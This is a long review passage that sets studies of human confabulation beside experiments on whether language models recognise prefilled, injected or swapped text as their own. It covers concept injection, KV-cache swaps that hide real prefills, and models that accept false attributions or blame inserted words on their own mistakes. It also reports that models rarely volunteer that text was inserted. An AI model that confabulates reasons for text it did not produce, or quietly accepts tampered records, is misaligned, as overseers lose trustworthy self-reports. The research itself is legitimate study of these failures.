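People can also choose for themselves and be wrong about why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for their reasons, people mentioned qualities of the stockings, such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

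Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their preferences by consulting a theory about what usually makes someone prefer a thing, rather than by observing the actual cause. In a more direct test that they discuss, students judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers had varied facts such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' accounts of what had swayed them closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard the situation described, but mostly did not match what had really swayed them.

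The exception was the applicant's intelligence, where the students were right about what had influenced them, but so were the outsiders. People can therefore explain their own judgments correctly by using a good general theory, without special access to what happened in their minds.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that position may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, the last pair may really have seemed better made to them. A shopper who said "I liked the knit" would then be correctly reporting the immediate reason for the choice, without knowing what caused that impression.

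### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had not chosen.

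Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Counting every case in which someone later said they had suspected something raised the figure to 26 percent at most. People noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but making the two faces less alike did not improve detection overall.

The reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as specific, emotional and certain as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any, so that can't have been why he chose her.

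Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They and others have since found it outside the laboratory:

- In a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and then sampled their favourite again. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.
- In a survey on moral questions, the researchers reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Of 160 participants, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.
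- Before a Swedish election, the researchers altered people's answers to a political survey. People corrected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and almost half then said they would consider switching between the left and right coalitions.

A team in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, reproduced choice blindness but not the change in voting intentions in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). They also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they had not noticed the alteration. People may therefore have registered the alterations at some level, even though they did not report them. But people are probably also more likely to miss a change to an opinion they hold weakly, which would also lower average confidence in the unnoticed altered answers.

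People can also detect many more of the swaps with help. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) repeated the face experiment, and for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. This shows that a low detection rate reflects how researchers ask, as well as what people are able to know. It doesn't prove that participants recovered their real reasons, because the interview may simply have strengthened their memory of the face.

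It can even be uncertain whether a person made a choice before or after another event. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, participants had to choose quickly from several options before one was highlighted at random. When the highlighting came very soon after they thought they had chosen, they reported having chosen the highlighted option more often than chance allows. The highlighting had affected their choice, or at least their report of it, even though it seemed to come afterwards.

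### Does it follow that conscious will is an illusion?

Wegner drew a much larger conclusion from errors of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes act without feeling that they willed the act, and sometimes feel that they willed something they did not cause.
2. The process that produces the feeling must therefore differ from the process that produces the act.
3. The feeling is therefore an inference, and people do not directly perceive their thoughts causing their acts.
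4. Conscious thoughts therefore don't cause the acts that they seem to cause. Unconscious processes produce both.

The errors are real, although some are smaller than Wegner suggested. The next two steps are reasonable, provided that "inference" allows for signals from the motor system. The last step fails. The philosopher Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, draws a comparison with vision. A hologram can make someone see an orange that isn't there, but it doesn't follow that oranges never cause people to see oranges. Similarly, a feeling of will without the matching cause shows only that the feeling can have more than one source.

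Nahmias argues that to establish the last step, Wegner would need evidence that the brain processes underlying conscious intentions do not affect the processes that produce behaviour. Wegner's diagram of the mind has no arrow from thought to action, but none of his experiments tested whether there should be one. Showing that the two systems are separate would not be enough, since separate systems can still affect each other.

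Wegner also had evidence from Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began to build up before people were aware of intending to move. Nahmias replies that this activity may be only an urge, and that the later intention could still affect the movement.

Wegner also stressed that people cannot perceive the complicated processes behind their actions. Nahmias accepts this but says it makes their experience incomplete rather than false. Nobody sees the molecules when one billiard ball strikes another, but the first ball still moves the second. An experience is an illusion only if it represents something that isn't so, and Nahmias doubts that people experience themselves as infallible about their own motives, since most know they are sometimes wrong about them.

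Wegner made inconsistent claims. Nahmias quotes him as writing that our sense of being a conscious agent is "technically wrong all the time", but also that he had left aside whether thought causes action. The second, weaker position is much easier to defend. In his lecture, Wegner called the experience of will the mind's compass, which shows people where they are going but not how the boat is steered. But a compass can be accurate without turning the rudder, and Wegner accepted that the feeling of will often matches the real cause.

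One of Wegner's own examples supports this. When the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient's brain and made the patient's hand move smoothly, as if on purpose, the patient told him, "I didn't do that, you did that." Wegner used the case to show that a movement can look voluntary and feel unwilled, but the patient was also right that Penfield had caused the movement.

An earlier intention might affect an act even if the intention just before it turned out to have no effect. Nahmias distinguishes an intention to act now from a plan to act later, such as a plan made in the morning to go jogging after work. People often carry out such plans without thinking of them at the time, and still regard the act as their own. None of Wegner's experiments provides evidence about plans of this kind.

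The philosopher Alfred Mele, another of Wegner's critics, points to studies of people who write down when and where they will do something. In one, every woman who made such a plan for a breast self-examination did one within the month, compared with about half of those who intended to but made no such plan. This is good evidence that forming a plan affects later behaviour, though it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from being conscious of the plan.

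Nahmias's argument that conscious intentions cause actions is less secure than his criticism of Wegner. He argues that the brain is so interconnected that conscious intentions are unlikely to be cut off from action, which is plausible, but he doesn't measure it. He also relies partly on his own sense of what acting feels like. But he doesn't need to prove that intentions cause actions to show that Wegner hasn't proved the opposite.

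### Where the errors gather

The experiments also don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because the researchers chose situations that would produce mistakes. In the face study, people misdescribed their choice after someone secretly swapped the photograph in front of them. Without the swap, people who look at the photograph and say what is attractive about it will often name what attracted them in the first place. They may construct the explanation in the same way in both cases, but only the swap guarantees that it will be wrong.

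In each of these cases, the real cause was hard to detect and another believable explanation was available. Facilitators could barely feel their own contribution, and they believed the child in front of them was literate. Shoppers did not notice the effect of position, but they could see and touch the stockings. Both groups were sincere but wrong, and in the face study the false explanations were as confident and detailed as the others.

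This part of the human evidence applies to any system that reports on itself, and it suggests where to look for errors in language models. A caller who prefills a model's answer hides the real source of the words, and the Assistant is a believable alternative source because the text usually sounds like something it would write.

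## The view that models consult stored intentions

Someone who writes part of a model's answer controls the words and the label that marks them as the model's, but usually not the activations the model had already computed. Those activations favour some replies over others, and the model can draw on them later. Lindsey argues, as do G. and Lindsey, that some models do this when asked whether they meant what they said. On this view, a model's report of intent at least sometimes comes from comparing the text in its turn with what it had been about to produce.

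This claim is only about what models can do. Lindsey describes introspection in current models as highly unreliable and says it still usually fails. He suspects models use several narrow mechanisms, each suited to one kind of question, and finds no evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states.

Researchers can test this view by changing a model's stored state while keeping the text of the conversation the same. If the model consults that state, its report should change.

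### Planting an intention

Lindsey changes stored states by concept injection, which means adding to a model's activations a pattern that stands for a chosen concept. To get the pattern for bread, he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

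Here $h(\text{bread})$ is the list of numbers at one chosen layer, and $b$ runs over the 100 comparison words. The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. Lindsey then added the pattern at the same layer while the model was processing some other text:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 16. The pattern is a reasonable stand-in for an intention to say "bread" because it comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread. But Lindsey warns that it may also have other meanings for the model.

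He used these patterns in the experiment where Claude disowned the word "bread". He ran it on 50 random pairs, each made up of a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and a prefilled word. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1. Another Claude model judged whether Claude called the word intentional or accidental in each answer. He calls the share of answers in which Claude disowned the word the "apology rate".

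Without injection, Opus 4.1 usually denied having meant the word. When Lindsey injected the matching concept while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled reply, it apologised less often and more often claimed to have meant the word, although the visible conversation was the same.

The model also invented reasons for having thought of the word. In the "bread" example, it offered an explanation and then backed away from it, apparently because it was implausible. In another example, the explanation was plausible enough for the model to state it confidently. Both explanations were confabulations, since the word was there only because Lindsey had put it there. People similarly invented reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

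Lindsey did not count an answer as an apology if the model first said it had meant the word and then backtracked. The judge also saw at most 20 tokens of each answer. Some answers counted as acceptances may therefore have ended with the model expressing doubt.

### What the controls rule out

Injection might simply disturb the model and make it more agreeable. To check this, Lindsey injected a random concept unrelated to the prefilled word. The model apologized less often with the matching concept than with either a random concept or no injection.

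The model might also accept "bread" because the concept of bread is active when it answers the question. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept later, while the model was reading "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" This did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the prefilled word.

Last, he checked whether the injection had overwritten the model's information about the sentence. He measured how accurately the model could copy it out under the same injections, and Opus 4.1 could still do this at moderate strengths.

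This check leaves a gap, because a model could copy the sentence about the clock perfectly and still, because of the injection, represent it as related to bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible reply, and the model could approve it by working out afresh what it would have said, without consulting any earlier plan. Lindsey allows for this possibility. The experiment shows that the report depends on activations from before the reply, but not how close those activations are to a finished intention.

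The injection reduced apologies most at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. In Lindsey's tests, the model was best at noticing an injected thought or telling it apart from text when the injection was about two thirds of the way through, but injecting there did not reduce apologies. The model therefore seems to use different processes to check its replies and to report its thoughts. If so, good performance on one kind of self-report does not reliably predict good performance on another.

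Lindsey suggests that a part of the model called an attention head might perform the check. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with keys stored at earlier tokens, then copies in information, called values, from the positions that match best. If the query represented the word in the reply and the key represented the word the model had predicted, the head could detect whether they agree. This is still a hypothesis, because he has not identified the heads responsible in this experiment. Such a check may exist because developers train Claude to resist prefills that push it out of character.

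Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect among the Claude models Lindsey compared, but many others showed some effect. For each model, however, he reports the largest reduction in apologies across all layers and strengths. With 50 trials per setting, a few settings will show a reduction by luck, so the small effects in the other models are weak evidence.

### How a grounded report can be false

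In their I Spy study, Wegner and Wheatley similarly planted a thought in people's minds just before someone else acted. The controls are similar too, if we include Wegner's later study of people watching a helper's hands in a mirror.

| Timing and content of the thought | People | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches, comes before | Hearing the toy's name 1 or 5 seconds before the stop raised ratings of intention | Injecting the prefilled word's concept before the word reduced apologies |
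| Matches, comes after | Hearing the name 1 second after the stop did not | Injecting the concept on the later question had no similar effect |
| Does not match | Hearing instructions that did not match the hands' movements barely changed ratings of control | Injecting a random concept could not account for the reduction |

In one respect, the model's error is clearer than the students', because the model contributed nothing to the prefilled word, while the students may have helped stop the cursor.

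The experiment gives reasons both to trust and to doubt such reports. Claude's answer passes Lindsey's test of a grounded report, since a different internal state would have produced a different answer. But this dependence also made the answer false, because the experimenters had injected the state and it had not caused the word. If the answer had depended only on how badly "bread" fits a sentence about a clock, the injection would not have changed it, and Claude would have gone on correctly calling the word an accident.

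Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, which few people have. But a check of this kind can also fail without injection, because it compares a plan with a text and doesn't establish who wrote the text. If a caller prefills what the model was about to produce anyway, the plan and the text will match, and the model will have no reason to disown the words. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that models detected fewer insertions when the inserted text imitated examples of their own answers. The models may have been comparing the text with their usual style and not with a stored plan, but an imitation would defeat either check.

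### Confidence on the model's own text

A model might also recognise its own text without anyone asking it to. To look for signs of this, G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm) if two tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible.

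Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. But chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides their author. For a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model process all five sets of answers as if they were the Assistant's. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictably than the others can't explain this, because its text would then have had the lowest entropy for every model.

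The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. It also depended on post-training. The version of Llama trained only on raw text had nearly the same entropy on its successor's answers as on other models' answers.

G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, to trace how the effect develops. The effect first appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Training on people's preferences between answers extended it to text outside that turn. It's surprising that these two stages were enough to produce the effect, because neither requires a model to learn from its own outputs.

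A model could show this effect without having any idea of itself as an author. Its own text consists mostly of tokens that it would have predicted, and predictable text may make it more confident about what comes next. To test this, G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

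$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

$H$ and $H'$ are the entropy before and after the added token. $S$ is the token's surprise, which is large when the model gave the token a low probability. When a model samples its own tokens, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so the first term on the right tends to cancel out. For web text, $\beta$ was close to zero, so entropy rose or fell only when a token was more or less surprising than expected. In chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

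G. and Lindsey also found patterns in Llama's activations that tracked surprise. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. Surprise therefore helps cause the effect, although they don't claim to have the whole mechanism. The word "recognition" somewhat overstates this effect, since a stranger's text would presumably produce it too if it were close enough to what the model would have written.

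There is more direct evidence that the model keeps to a plan. Llama usually chooses a topic before it starts to answer an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". G. and Lindsey took a short opening, such as "Haggis is", from the model's answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They then prefilled it as the start of the answer to either that request or the open one.

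In all eight subject areas, the rest of the answer had higher entropy when the opening followed the open request, where the model had probably planned to write about something else. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the abstract, discussion and figure caption all match this result.) The open request might produce more uncertainty simply because it allows more kinds of answer, but the version of Llama without post-training showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because it had no settled plan and "Haggis is" narrowed the possible answers.

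### Swapping what the model stored

These measurements don't show that a model can report the mismatch. To test this, G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. Llama had to answer the user's request, check its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

They then interfered with the model's cache, which stores the keys and values for every earlier token. They replaced the entries for the user's request with those from a different request, and left the visible text unchanged. They did this in two ways:

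- **Causing a false alarm.** Llama freely chose a food to write about, and without interference it correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced the stored entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", and the model disowned its own answer. They managed this in all eight subject areas.
- **Hiding a real prefill.** The researchers prefilled an opening about haggis after the open request, and Llama correctly detected it. When they replaced the stored entries with those for "Describe haggis", the opening matched what was in the cache and the model accepted it. This worked in all five areas that they tested, which were the ones where short prefills had reliably led to detection.

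In those five areas, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. The false alarms were less consistent than "all eight" suggests, because G. and Lindsey counted an area as a success if the swap worked at any of the moments they tried. Swapping at the first token of the answer worked in five of the eight areas.

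People can also fail to recognise an action as their own when its result doesn't match their prediction. Toida cites an experiment in which people felt less strongly that their movement had caused a sound when the sound was delayed.

G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores its intent at the user's tokens and compares it with the answer. The swaps show that the verdict depends on what is stored there, but those entries also represent the request itself. Anyone who believed the user had said "Describe haggis" would find an answer about pizza suspicious and see nothing wrong with one about haggis. The model may therefore have compared its answer with the question rather than with a plan.

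That explanation works less well for the prefills that Llama detected before any swap. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so comparing it with the question alone would give Llama no reason to reject it. Llama might still have noticed that "Haggis is" is an abrupt opening. A cleaner test would change only the planned food and keep the stored request the same, much as other researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in Claude's activations.

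The reasons Llama gave for its verdicts don't help settle this. In one example, it justified a correct verdict of "prefilled" by saying that its first sentence was more poetic than usual. The researchers had told it to look for changes in style, so this was an obvious thing to say. But in the cache experiments, the verdict changed while the answer stayed the same, so style can't have caused the change.

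### Why recognition and reports come apart

G. and Lindsey found two reasons to think that Llama does not detect a prefill by how surprising the text is. The first is timing. Surprise affects the model's confidence at each token of the answer. But the swap still changed the verdict when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine the answer. The model must have made the comparison at that point, in response to the request for a verdict.

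The researchers also split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the activation patterns that track surprise and entropy, and the rest. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the same effect as the whole swap. The information that changed the verdict therefore did not pass through the surprise patterns they had identified, though the model may represent surprise in other ways they did not find.

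This could explain a disagreement in earlier research. According to G. and Lindsey, one study found that models acting as judges prefer text that they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and that this accounts for much of their preference for their own writing. Another found that predictability was a poor guide to whether a small Llama model would claim to have written a text. Both findings can be right if the preference comes from one process and explicit claims of authorship come from another.

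Wang and colleagues found a similar separation by looking only at models' behaviour. Across eight models, how well a model detected inserted text was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with how often it moved away from the position the text argued for. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much better at detecting it but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer because it prefers that answer, without recognising that any text was inserted.

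The human distinction between a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency is a helpful comparison, as long as "feeling" refers only to the automatic process. Both people and models can respond automatically to a mismatch without explicitly judging that someone else was responsible.

The gap was extreme in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), which altered models' answers while the models were writing them. Each time a model produced the word "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 openly available models on 100 simple factual questions, using 100 replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", which might have served as a hint because it refers to false memories.

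Uncertainty and surprise rose after the replacements in all 19 models. Yet the models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1 percent of their replies, and no single model did so in more than 1.3 percent. When models commented on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. In one model's answer to how many days there are in a week, the program replaced a word with "Rowboat." The model then wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Another wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and a third attributed the word to a typing error in the user's question.

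The first two models took responsibility for a word they had not produced. Opus 4.1 was usually right to call the word "bread" an accident. But if "accident" means its own slip, Opus 4.1 made the same mistake as the model that apologised for "Rowboat". Neither told its user that someone else had supplied the word.

Cetoli's test probably underestimates what the models could detect. Nobody asked them whether anything was wrong, and the program kept replacing "the" in any explanation they attempted. Depending on the model, between 62 and 97 percent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The rise in surprise is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because an out-of-place word would disturb a model's predictions no matter who wrote the text. Still, the false explanations show that a model will readily describe outside interference as its own mistake.

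### Recognising a role instead of an author

A model's report of who wrote a text can depend on an internal state unrelated to intentions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or a system message, where developers put their general instructions. They asked 25 openly available models who had written it. The models had not necessarily generated any of the texts, so only the label differed.

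In 13 of the models, the activations clearly distinguished the Assistant's message from the other two. Seven of those 13 also attributed the message to themselves when asked, but none of the 12 models without this distinction did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, assigned a probability of 0.77 to having written the text when it carried the Assistant's label, and at most 0.07 when it did not.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models, testing one with and without a reasoning step. When they gave the Assistant's message the mark of a user's message, the models stopped claiming it. When they gave a user's message the Assistant's mark, the models became more likely to claim it, though the size of this effect varied widely. The models still answered unrelated questions about the message after the edits, and editing random directions in the activations had much less effect.

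These reports also meet Lindsey's grounding criterion, but the internal state they depend on represents the label on the text, and a caller can put that label on any text. The label is correct in ordinary use, so a model that relies on it will usually be right about what it wrote, but it will be wrong about a prefill unless some other cue outweighs the label. In Lindsey's experiment, the mismatch between "bread" and the earlier activations was apparently enough to outweigh it.

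The findings about labels and intentions are compatible because a model may use both, much as people combine different cues according to cue integration theory. Nobody has yet measured how a language model weighs a label against a stored intention when the two conflict.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B are no longer among the most capable models, and the evidence from other models is mixed. Two LessWrong posts, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* and *Introspection or entropy?*, report results from open models that cast doubt on introspection. Both tested whether models notice injected thoughts, so they don't directly challenge the prefill experiment, which seems to depend on a different process.

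Wang and colleagues tested newer models on inserted text. In one experiment, they replaced some of the Assistant's turns in existing conversations with text from another source, then asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn had been altered. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate an altered turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. Because the study measured only behaviour, it can't show whether the models consulted stored intentions.

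The models rarely used this ability unprompted. When the researchers asked them only to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An overseer who waits for a model to volunteer that it did not write something will therefore miss most cases.

Opus 4.5 seemed far better at recognising messages that weren't its own when Wang and colleagues inserted a record of serious misconduct. It continued from the record but, when asked afterwards, disowned the earlier messages 88 percent of the time. The researchers had no records of the model actually behaving that badly, so they couldn't check whether it would have disowned those too. The model may have been relying on its idea of how the Assistant behaves, in which case it would also deny real misconduct.

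Lindsey asked about a single word in a short exchange and worded the question only one way. G. and Lindsey used simple requests and acknowledge that they did not study agents, whose sessions mix the model's own text with large amounts of material from files, websites and tools. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who showed models long records of software repair work. Opus 4.5 was better than any other model at telling its own records from those of others, but it did little better than chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. If either model were comparing the text with stored plans, it's hard to see why the kind of task should matter so much. The models were more likely using cues such as style, formatting and the way an agent uses its tools.

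## The view that models reconstruct their reasons afterwards

On the reconstruction view, models answer most questions about their own past using evidence that any reader of the transcript could use, as when a model judges authorship by style and formatting. When a user asks "Why did you choose that?", the model composes an answer afterwards that fits the visible text and what it has learned about why people usually make such choices. It can produce this answer whether or not it made the decision that the answer describes.

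Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a model sometimes has no earlier decision to report, and may have settled on an option only when it answered the question. He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or reason already existed.

A reconstructed report can still be true, as the students' accounts of how they judged the job applicant's intelligence were. But if models reconstruct their reasons, we would expect them to explain choices they never made as readily as ones they did, and to change their accounts when someone alters the record of what they did.

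### A secret number that no run had chosen

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the argument with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot is asked to think of the object, and the user gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This could not happen if it had settled on one object at the start.

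Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, ran many games of this kind. They gave a model ten numbers and told it to pick one secretly, then had a second model try to guess it. After each turn, they asked the first model which number it had picked, using a copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the game. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 percent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed in every turn. When the options were named things such as animals, the models changed their answers in 11 to 38 percent of turns. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift during a conversation.

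Shkolnikov's explanation is that the models had no hidden goal that could drift. He showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The program running the experiment wrote "DONE" itself, along with the answers to five later yes-or-no questions. Every run of a game therefore reached the final question with the same transcript. A model's activations depend only on the text it has processed, so they were the same too.

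When asked "Which option did you choose?", the models gave answers spread across all ten options. If one run produces 3 and another produces 7, the difference must have arisen when the program sampled the answer, because everything before that point was the same. Neither number can therefore be a record of an earlier choice unique to that run.

The models did much better when the conversation contained a choice:

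| What the conversation contained before the question | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Answers across all ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9 percent of the probability |
| A choice that the model had sampled earlier | The same choice in about 99 percent of cases |

In a variant where both models had to give the number itself instead of its position in the list, they recovered the established choice in all 160 cases.

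Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. Their explanations supported whichever option sampling had produced. When the conversation supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), the model repeated that reason. So a model can give a sensible justification for an option it picked by chance, much as people in the face study justified photographs they had not picked.

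The tests cover only two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They come from different families, and both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The figures may differ for other models, but the main argument doesn't depend on the figures. In any model, if two runs are identical until the question, nothing before the question can explain why their answers differ.

The comparison with Luo and colleagues is less clear-cut. Shkolnikov found that models changed their answers from turn to turn when they had no established choice, and hardly at all when they had one. But his scripted answers gradually ruled out every option except 8. Some of the apparent drift was therefore correct play, because a model that named option 3 early on had to change its answer to stay consistent, while a model that already had option 8 in its instructions never did.

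### What identical runs leave open

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. They consider a chatbot that draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the public conversation:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the chatbot has picked the word, the board shows "_A_E", and the user guesses K. If the word is CAKE, the chatbot must fill in the K, and if it is GAME, it must say that there is no K. But the public conversation, including the user's new message, is the same in both cases, so the chatbot replies with the same probabilities and can't be reliably right in both.

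Many models reason privately before they reply, and could write down a word there. But according to Baldelli and colleagues, a standard chat interface discards the private reasoning between turns, so the word is lost by the next turn.

They tested this by splitting a game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret word was some other word that fitted the board. A consistent player would say yes only to the word it had revealed. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, and so did models with memory systems that retrieve facts from earlier in a conversation.

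The theorem rules out only a secret that varies from game to game while the public text stays the same. A chatbot that always picked CAKE after the same opening message could still play consistently without writing anything down. This matters for reports of intent because the chatbot's activations could represent the word before it appeared, and that state could help cause its replies. Shkolnikov's argument leaves the same possibility open, and he accepts that models can contain representations of a target.

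The secret-number result is compatible with the evidence that models form plans, because a plan can be the same in every run without appearing in the transcript. When G. and Lindsey asked a model fifty times to think of a food, it tended to pick the same one. The text determines the model's activations, but someone reading the transcript can't see what those activations contain.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) provides more evidence that models can settle on an answer early. It tracked a model's preference among a fixed set of possible answers as the model wrote, and found that the preference often settled before the answer appeared. In eight cases where the final answer was wrong, the preference had settled on that answer about 19 tokens before it appeared, on average. The researchers could also recover the preference from summaries of the model's activations.

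A preference of this kind shows which answer the model would favour if it had to answer at that moment. It is not quite a decision, because later text could still change it. Even so, the claim that models never have an earlier decision to consult is too strong. That claim is most convincing for cases like ten arbitrary numbers, where the text gives little reason to prefer one option.

### Telling people and models that they chose the other option

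If models take their past choices from the record, a false record should produce a false report. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*, using the method Johansson and Hall used to show choice blindness in people. Wu was interested in post-training data, which developers often collect by asking people, and increasingly other models, to pick the better of two AI responses. If these judges don't notice when someone swaps their choice, their stated preferences may be less stable than developers assume.

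In the human part of the study, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some comparisons, they saw the response they had picked on a new page and were asked for their reasons. On four trials per person, the page showed the other response instead, under a heading that falsely labelled it as their selection. They could no longer see the two responses side by side.

People failed to object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

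But most of the reasons did not come from the swapped text:

| What the reason referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person said that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response they had really picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly drew on the false record. More than a third matched the original response, which was no longer on the screen, so those participants were apparently relying on memory even though they had not reported the swap. Nine people who objected to none of the swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed and not bothered to complain. The 91 percent therefore measures how rarely people object, and overstates how often they make up reasons for a choice they never made.

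In the other part of the study, fifteen models compared 200 pairs of responses. For each pair, the model picked one response and explained why. In the next message, Wu wrote as if the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. The model's first answer was still in the conversation.

Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. A model that accepted it could reverse its reasons. In one comparison from a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same response as focused and clear after Wu attributed the choice of that response to it. It corrected the other 99 false attributions in the pilot.

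Wu then repeated the test with only the model's choice in its first answer, without the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted 51.7 percent of the false attributions, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in three other models, and it fell in one. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution with or without their earlier reasoning.

The paper's abstract concludes that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring", and that removing the reasoning raises blindness from near zero to over 50 percent. This is stronger than the results support, because the large increase occurred in DeepSeek-R1 and was not typical of the models tested. If all the models had detected false attributions by matching them against their earlier reasons, removing those reasons should have made all of them worse at detection. Wu is more careful when discussing the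 experiment, writing that some models match text superficially while others reliably retrieve the relevant information from the conversation.

The experiment also can't show whether the successful models monitor themselves, because the letter of the chosen response stayed in the transcript and a model could correct Wu by reading it. A model that accepted a false attribution might have recognised the error and gone along with the user anyway. To test whether a model can recover a choice from its activations, a researcher would have to remove the letter too, or alter the activations and leave the text alone, as Lindsey did.

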